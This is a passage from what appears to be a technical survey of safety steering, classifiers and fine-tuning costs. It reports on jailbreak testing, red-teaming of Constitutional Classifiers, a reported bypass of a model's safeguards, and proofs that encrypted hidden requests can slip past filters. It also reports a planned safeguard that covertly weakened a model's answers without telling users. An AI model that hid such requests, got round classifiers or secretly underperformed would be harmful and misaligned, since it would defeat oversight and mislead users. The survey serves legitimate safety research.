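| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0–10% → 0–2% | 46–50% → 3–4% | 81.5% → 78.8% | 15.6% → 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0–26% → 0–8% | 3% → 1–2% | 93.2% → 93.3% | 13.6% → 15.8% |

The second column shows why the attacker's access matters. SafeDecoding, an earlier steering method that also mixes two models' probabilities, cut Vicuna's rate to between 0% and 4% on the automated jailbreaks but left it at about 66% when the attacker had already begun the model's answer. Testing only with prompts would have missed this weakness.

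Shen and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' method to train the small model to break off harmful answers. That training could explain why the gate succeeds when an answer has already begun. But SafeDecoding still failed more than half the time on Vicuna when Shen and colleagues gave it the same small model, so the gate itself seems to matter.

In Shen and colleagues' own results, the method made the models less helpful, which contradicts their claim that it reduces unsafe answers without increasing false rejection. Errors on XSTest rose for all three models. On FalseReject, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, the score for useful answers fell from 79.2% to 65.0% for Vicuna, from 22.0% to 16.5% for Llama and from 60.0% to 45.1% for Qwen3.

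The self-rating is probably a weak point, because a prompt that misleads the large model may also lead it to rate the risk as low, which keeps α at 0.1 for the whole answer. In a separate experiment on Vicuna, Shen and colleagues dropped the self-rating and fixed α at 0.75. With the two lower gate thresholds, the automated jailbreaks succeeded between 0% and 2% of the time. This was slightly less often than with the self-rating, but the difference is only a few answers and may be chance. The three jailbreak methods predate the gate, so the results are weak evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who studies it.

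### Classifiers in commercial use

The most thorough adversarial tests of separate scorers come from Anthropic, which trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples based on a written list of what the model may and may not help with. The classifiers block answers instead of steering them, so the tests show how well a scorer resists attack but not how a steering program would use its scores.

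Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic reports that the improved first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and that a public competition turned up one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many questions.

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced separate classifiers for prompts and answers with one that reads the whole exchange. They then added a classifier that uses less computation to screen everything and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening by computing a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations at each token. When the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model also scores it, and the system combines the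 two scores with nearly equal weight.

The probe's training shows how a blocking scorer differs from a steering one. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% throughout the opening. That forecast is right for steering, but a blocking system that acted on it would stop harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm, so its score can stay low until harm appears.

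Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious failure means that an attack got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
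| One classifier for the exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found an attack that got all eight questions answered at that level of detail. This is much stronger evidence than results on a fixed set of prompts, because the red-teamers could adapt to the defence. It doesn't establish the ranking of the four systems, though. If the first and last were equally easy to break, the last would still do this well about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions changed along the way. Experts working outside the competition found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

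The drop in added computation is clearer. Anthropic puts it at about 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. It also reports that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the older system in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison had a rate of only 0.073%. Much of the drop therefore came before the new design. They measured the 0.05% by running the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything.

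The probe alone missed roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. Its scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. The probe therefore seems to detect different things from a separate classifier, though it would still be a risk if it shared the model's blind spots. However, the people who wrote these attempts were not trying to fool the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

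### What happened after a release

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a public test of this kind of defence. The model's classifiers sent risky requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said the classifiers would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. SecurityWeek reported that before the release, participants in a competition lasting more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak.

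Within days, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government received a report that Amazon researchers had found a narrower way past the safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same tasks, so the practical harm was probably small. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. A separate scorer has the advantage that a company can repair it without retraining the main model, but this repair also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests.

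Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the boundary would reach nothing dangerous. This was especially difficult in biology because, as Anthropic explains, research into a treatment sometimes requires scientists to produce the compounds that cause the disease. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company had cut its biology blocks by about 85% by August, while still barring work in areas such as virology.

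One of Fable 5's safeguards was much closer to steering. Anthropic planned to weaken the model's answers to requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the company's list of possible methods, which included modifying the prompt, steering vectors and a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible after researchers accused it of secret sabotage.

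The company's explanation, which Willison also quotes, was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can have a narrower target. Steering in general can be invisible in this way. An attacker who gets a refusal knows the attempt failed, but one who gets a steered answer may not. A steered answer also leaves an honest user unsure whether the model has given its best answer.

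Cunningham and colleagues suggest future work on feeding the classifier's signals into the sampling process. That would turn their system from a filter into a steering method, and its record under attack might not carry over.

### The limits of filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, there are language models for which no sufficiently fast filter can catch every harmful prompt, however well engineered it is.

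The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that somebody can set quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The classic one asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

which means squaring r repeatedly, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n. The number n is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut. With n = 77 and t = 10, the exponent is 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace it with the remainder of 1,024 divided by 6 × 10, which is 4, and so needs two squarings instead of ten. Real puzzles use numbers far too large to factor.

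The argument then goes as follows:

1. Somebody encrypts a harmful request so that reading it requires solving a puzzle. The result looks like random digits.
2. A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random digits to choose its words. If it uses these digits instead, its prompts look like any others.
3. The target model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.
4. A filter with much less computing time can't solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one. If it accepts harmless prompts, it has to accept this one as well.

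This theorem assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it, and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide the digits. Most importantly, it assumes a model built to decode prompts with hidden digits. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. The theorem doesn't show that any existing model behaves this way.

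Two further theorems show that slower filters can also be evaded, including any that run in polynomial time, but they assume that the model cooperates with malicious users through a secret or public key. Another theorem extends the result to filters that rewrite prompts, using watermarks (hidden signals in text) that survive the rewriting.

Filters on answers have a different limit. Ball and colleagues prove that a model can produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can check, like the eventual effects of a complicated business plan. They note that a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise in the text. The theorem is therefore more worrying for advice whose consequences nobody can foresee than for plainly written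 weapon instructions, which a scorer could still catch.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, which favours building judgment into the weights. But their theorems don't show that training would do this reliably. The theorems also don't rule out a scorer that reads the model's internal states. In the first proof, the model has to decode the hidden request before following it, so a probe might detect the decoded request. It is an open question whether a simple linear probe would.

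### Attackers who hold the weights

External scorers can't protect a model once an attacker has its weights. Test-Time Safety Alignment, for example, needs access to the prompt's embeddings. Anyone running an openly released model has that access and could add the method, but an attacker with the same weights can run the model without it.

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. This lets Anthropic give cybersecurity teams abilities that it withholds from the public. It also means that anyone who stole the weights would get those abilities without the classifiers, and would face only the refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model.

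Trained refusals protect against people who use the weights without modifying them. But a determined user with access to the weights can remove much of the safety training by fine-tuning the model on a fairly small set of examples. Qi and colleagues also reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it.

One reason is that safety training tends to suppress harmful knowledge without deleting it, so further training only has to undo the suppression. Ball and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lee and colleagues, which found that DPO taught a model to avoid producing toxic text but left what it had learned about such text in place.

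Tamper-resistance methods are meant to make it harder to remove a model's safeguards through further training. Some simulate an attacker's training during safety training and adjust the weights to slow it down. Others try to erase dangerous knowledge, or leave the relevant material out of the original training data so that there is less to recover. These methods can only make an attack more difficult, because someone with enough data and computing power could teach the model the missing material again. The extra work could still stop many attackers, whereas external steering adds no work for someone who simply runs the model without it.

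Distilled steering, as in BOND and PACT, also goes wherever the weights go, and further training can remove it like any other trained safety.

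## What each approach costs

The cost of a safety method includes preparing it, running it on each request and updating it when the safety rules change. Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes before release, while most of the cost of steering comes afterwards, so which is cheaper depends on how heavily people use the model and how often the rules change.

### A break-even estimate

A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations to process one token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training needs about 6P per token, because it also involves working backwards through the network to calculate how to change each parameter. *GradAlign* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, takes these standard approximations from Kaplan et al. (2020).

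Fine-tuning on D tokens therefore costs about 6PD operations. Best-of-N writes N drafts and delivers one, so each token that reaches a user costs an extra 2P(N − 1). The two costs are equal after

6PD / (2P(N − 1)) = 3D/(N − 1)

served tokens. With D at 100 million and N at 16, that is 20 million tokens, or 40,000 answers of 500 tokens each. A large chat service would pass that point within a day, while a small research project might never reach it. The size of the model cancels out.

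Changing the assumptions moves the result considerably:

| Assumption | Break-even, in served tokens |
|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 20 million |
| Reinforcement learning on the same number of tokens | 33 million |
| Training uses the hardware a third as efficiently | 60 million |
| A scorer as large as the model reads every draft | 10 million |

The second row follows the accounting in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which includes generating answers during reinforcement learning and evaluating them with the reference model, as well as the update itself, for a total of about 10P per token. Reinforcement learning also uses many tokens per round. In *GradAlign*'s standard setting, a single round trains on 128 answers to each of 1,280 prompts, or about 98 million tokens at 600 tokens per answer. Ten such rounds would raise the break-even point tenfold.

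*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) assumes that fine-tuning takes nine times as much compute as a forward pass in practice, rather than the three times expected from the arithmetic alone. The third row uses this assumption. The resulting 60 million is probably too high, because generating text one token at a time also uses hardware inefficiently.

These figures exclude the cost of collecting data. People have to label answers for fine-tuning, but a steering scorer often needs the same labels, so this cost doesn't clearly favour either approach.

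Operation counts are also a poor guide to how long a user waits, because a computer can write several drafts at once. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, timed a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote several candidates for each step of its reasoning. Each step took 0.57 seconds with four candidates and 0.94 seconds with sixteen, only 1.6 times as long. The operator still pays for the extra processing. In a safety test priced at OpenAI's GPT-4o rates, *EcoAlign* (2025) found that best-of-five cost 5.6 times as much as a single answer and took 5.2 times as long, apparently with little benefit from parallel drafting. The safety score rose only from 55.2 to 58.8.

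### What steering adds to each text

The compute needed for token-level steering depends mostly on the size of the scorer and how often the program calls it. *SyRuP* (2026) compares several methods on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was to follow an operator's standing instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Time per token, relative to no steering | Peak memory | Average rating |
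|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.00 | 2.9 GB | 3.25 |
| Small network reading the model's internal states | 1.04 | 3.1 GB | 3.43 |
| Second pass through the same model | 2.02 | 3.0 GB | 3.68 |
| Small network and second pass | 2.18 | 3.1 GB | 3.95 |
| GenARM | 2.80 | 6.4 GB | 3.74 |
| ARGS | 5.13 | 10.2 GB | 3.19 |

The second pass shows how the model's next-token probabilities change when a neutral prompt replaces the operator's instructions, much as classifier-free guidance does for images. The small network adds almost no computing time, but it improved the answers less than the second pass or GenARM did. ARGS took five times as long and left the answers slightly worse than no steering. DeAL, which searches ahead before choosing a token, took nearly 17 times as long.

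These ratios should fall when the base model is much larger than the scorer. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, runs a 1.8-billion-parameter model alongside a 70-billion-parameter one. The small model adds only about 2.6% to the arithmetic, but generation takes about 1.1 times as long because the computer also has to move data and coordinate the two models.

Calling the scorer less often also speeds up generation. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a value network to steer the length of an answer. Calling the network at every token made generation 4.55 times slower, while calling it only at the 19.5% of tokens where the base model was uncertain made generation 1.90 times slower. Sparse junction steering applies the same principle to safety, and its results suggest that skipping the other tokens need not make the answers worse.

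A probe on the model's internal states avoids most of the extra computation that a separate scorer needs. The probe in Einbinder and colleagues' value filter has about 34 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the number in the model itself. It reads a state that the model has to compute anyway if it keeps the token, so accepting a token adds very little computation. Rejecting a token adds more, because the program then has to evaluate up to 39 alternatives. Overall, they found the filter's running time comparable to that of other token-level methods. Anthropic estimates that its latest classifiers add about 1% more computation, a figure that also depends on using a probe to screen most of the traffic.

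Probes can also reduce the compute that best-of-N requires. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) replaces the reward model with linear layers that have less than 0.005% as many parameters. This nearly eliminates the compute used for scoring, but the language model still has to generate all N drafts.

### What steering adds to each image

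Classifier-free guidance runs the diffusion model twice at each step, which roughly doubles the sampling time. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), it raised FLUX-dev's time per image from 25.59 to 50.39 seconds. Developers can avoid the second pass by training the guided behaviour into the weights, a form of the distillation described earlier. *SCALE* (2026) reports that such methods halve the computation needed for sampling, and that two of them add only 6% and 12% to the computation for each training step.

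The running time added by classifier guidance varies more. *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling* (Dinh, Liu and Xu, 2024) found that guidance doubled the running time of a 2021 model for images 64 pixels wide and added 40% for images 256 pixels wide. Computing the gradient at only 50 of the 250 steps reduced the 40% increase to 8%, with about the same image quality.

Methods that use the plug-in estimate must also backpropagate through the diffusion model. For diffusion posterior sampling, *DiffRGD* (2026) lists one forward and one backward pass per step. Here a backward pass takes roughly as long as a forward pass because it doesn't compute gradients for the weights. Guidance should therefore about double the sampling time, not counting the scorer. The CLIP-based energy steering described earlier added less, about 68%.

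Some corrections take far less time. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) adds 0.158 seconds per image to SAFREE, an existing steering method that takes 4.938 seconds. On Stable Diffusion 3, adding it to SAFREE cut the success rate of one set of attack prompts from 27.8% to 3.8%.

### Drafting with a smaller model

Guided Speculative Inference reduces the cost of best-of-N by having a small model write most of the drafts. For each step of reasoning, the program does the following:

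1. The small model writes n candidates, and a reward model gives each a score r.
2. The large model calculates how likely it would have been to write each candidate. The program changes the score to r + (1/λ) · log(P_large/P_small), where λ is the steering strength.
3. The program picks a candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × adjusted score).
4. If the chosen candidate's adjusted score is below 0.5, the program discards it, has the large model write n new candidates and picks one of those by reward.

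The adjustment corrects for drawing candidates from the small model instead of the large one. Multiplying P_small by exp(λ × adjusted score) gives P_large · exp(λr), which is the large model's tilted distribution before rescaling. The method saves time because the large model can evaluate every token of a finished candidate in a single pass, but would need one pass per token to generate it.

Geuter and colleagues tested two pairs of Qwen models. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model drafted steps for a 14-billion-parameter model, the method kept about 90% of the drafts. With sixteen candidates, it completed 51% more steps per second than best-of-N sampling from the large model, and accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. Its answers needed slightly more steps, so total time fell by at most 28% across the settings tested.

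The drafts provably approach the tilted distribution as the number of drafts grows, but the guarantee is weak at practical settings. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the strength of 20 used in the tests, it would take more than 10^17 drafts to guarantee a KL divergence below 1. The tests covered only mathematical and scientific reasoning. A safety version would need a scorer that recognises harm in an unfinished answer, and the small model might make different kinds of unsafe mistakes from the large one.

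### Delay as a danger for robots

Slow planning is a more serious problem for a robot than for a chatbot, because the robot may act on an outdated picture of the room. A person's arm moving at half a metre per second travels 20 centimetres while a robot plans for 0.4 seconds, and more than a metre if planning takes 2.2 seconds. Slow planning also gives the robot fewer chances to correct a movement. Even CS-Pi, which rarely had to revise its first plan on a real robot arm, took about twice as long per step as the unsteered policy.

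One remedy is to start with a faster policy. A one-step policy turns random noise into a short movement in a single run of the network, which leaves no denoising steps for gradient guidance to adjust. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, steer such a policy by changing the noise. Their method, INSPO, works as follows:

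1. The program takes between 8 and 32 noise samples. After the first plan, half of them come from the previous plan's best results.
2. It runs the policy on each sample, predicts where the robot would go and adds up the penalties for broken rules.
3. It shifts each sample in the direction that lowers the penalty. A further penalty keeps the noise close to the size the policy saw in training.
4. It repeats this until the part of a movement that the robot is about to carry out meets every rule, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If several qualify, it picks the one whose noise changed least.

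The robot carries out the first part of the movement and then plans again. Because every movement still comes from the policy, it is more likely to complete the task than a movement the program has altered directly.

The largest test used ten simulated tasks and 50 runs per method, with an obstacle that crossed the arm's usual path. The table shows the setting with the highest success rate for each method. A run succeeded if the arm finished the task without breaking a rule.

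| Method | Success | Runs with a violation | Average seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, unsteered | 4% | 96% | 0.40 |
| π0.5 with gradient guidance | 60% | 18% | 0.57 |
| One-step policy, unsteered | 8% | 92% | 0.12 |
| One-step policy, best of 32 | 6% | 94% | 0.15 |
| One-step policy with projection | 60% | 14% | 2.22 |
| One-step policy with INSPO | 86% | 2% | 0.43 |

Best-of-32 was fast but ineffective here, because the policy hardly ever proposed a safe movement. INSPO was much safer than the alternatives and faster than gradient guidance, but its speed comes from a one-step policy that has to be trained first. Steering made that policy more than three times slower. INSPO's planning time also varied widely (standard deviation 0.64 seconds), and the slowest plans matter more for safety than the average.

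On a real arm, INSPO succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for best-of-32 and 2 without steering. It averaged 0.06 seconds per plan on this simpler task. Chen and colleagues left projection out of these trials because it often exceeded their time limit. They acknowledge that the arm may drift from a safe plan while carrying it out, and that the robot needs a separate fail-safe for when the policy can't produce a safe movement.

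*VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) avoids searching. It leaves the large robot model frozen and trains a second policy with only 4.56 million parameters. The large model proposes eight steps of movement at a time. At every step, the small policy takes in that proposal, the robot's position and the location of up to three obstacles, then chooses the actual movement. The small policy can therefore react to a moving obstacle before the large model runs again.

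Training took about 82 million simulated steps, first without obstacles, then with fixed ones and finally with moving ones. The reward encourages the robot to stay near the proposed path but doesn't require it to follow the original timing, so it can wait for an obstacle to pass. When Zou and colleagues instead rewarded the robot for matching the large model's action at each step, average success on one task fell from 63% to 30%.

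With VLA-Stem, the robot finished without a collision in 52.8% of runs across six simulated settings with obstacles. The rate was 23.7% for a method that corrected the large model's movements with barrier functions. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the large model for each task and type of obstacle averaged about 17%, even with the best of several amounts of training data. That comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning, since VLA-Stem's small policy received exact obstacle positions while the fine-tuned models presumably worked from camera images. About one run in five with VLA-Stem still had a collision. The paper also gives no planning times, so VLA-Stem's speed advantage over a search is plausible but unmeasured.

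### When the rule changes

The break-even estimate applies to each rule separately. Fine-tuning saves computation only if the model generates enough tokens before the rule changes, and when customers want different rules, each customer has to use that many tokens. Suppose a thousand customers each use a million tokens, with the same computation figures as before. Fine-tuning takes a fiftieth of the extra computation of best-of-16 if they all share one rule, but twenty times that extra computation if each has a different rule and needs a separately fine-tuned model.

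Steering is better suited than fine-tuning to temporary constraints, such as a ban on discussing a court case until the verdict. Fine-tuning could take longer than the ban lasts, and developers would have to train and test the model again to remove the rule. With a suitable scorer, an operator can add the rule and delete it after the verdict.

The case for steering at sampling time is strongest for obstacles known only on site. No developer can train a model on the position of a glass that somebody has just put down, so the robot has to receive that information while it is working. INSPO adds each new obstacle as a term in its penalty. VLA-Stem takes the obstacle as an input, so it needs no retraining for a new obstacle of a familiar kind, but it would probably need retraining for a different kind of rule, such as a limit on force.

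An operator can add a word to a list of forbidden concepts in seconds, but needs a new scorer for a steering rule that no existing scorer can judge. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares three ways of steering images away from social bias. The methods needed 2.9 to 4.3 hours of preparation for each attribute or family of prompts, then took 2.85 to 3.34 seconds per image, compared with 1.78 seconds without steering. *SyRuP*'s small network works with only one base model, so an operator who changes models has to train the network again.

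Each added rule can also slow generation. In *When Safety Collides* (2026), one form of image guidance took about a second longer for each category of harm it checked, and an image took 10.2 seconds with seven categories. A service that keeps adding permanent rules this way will take longer to generate every image, including the harmless ones.
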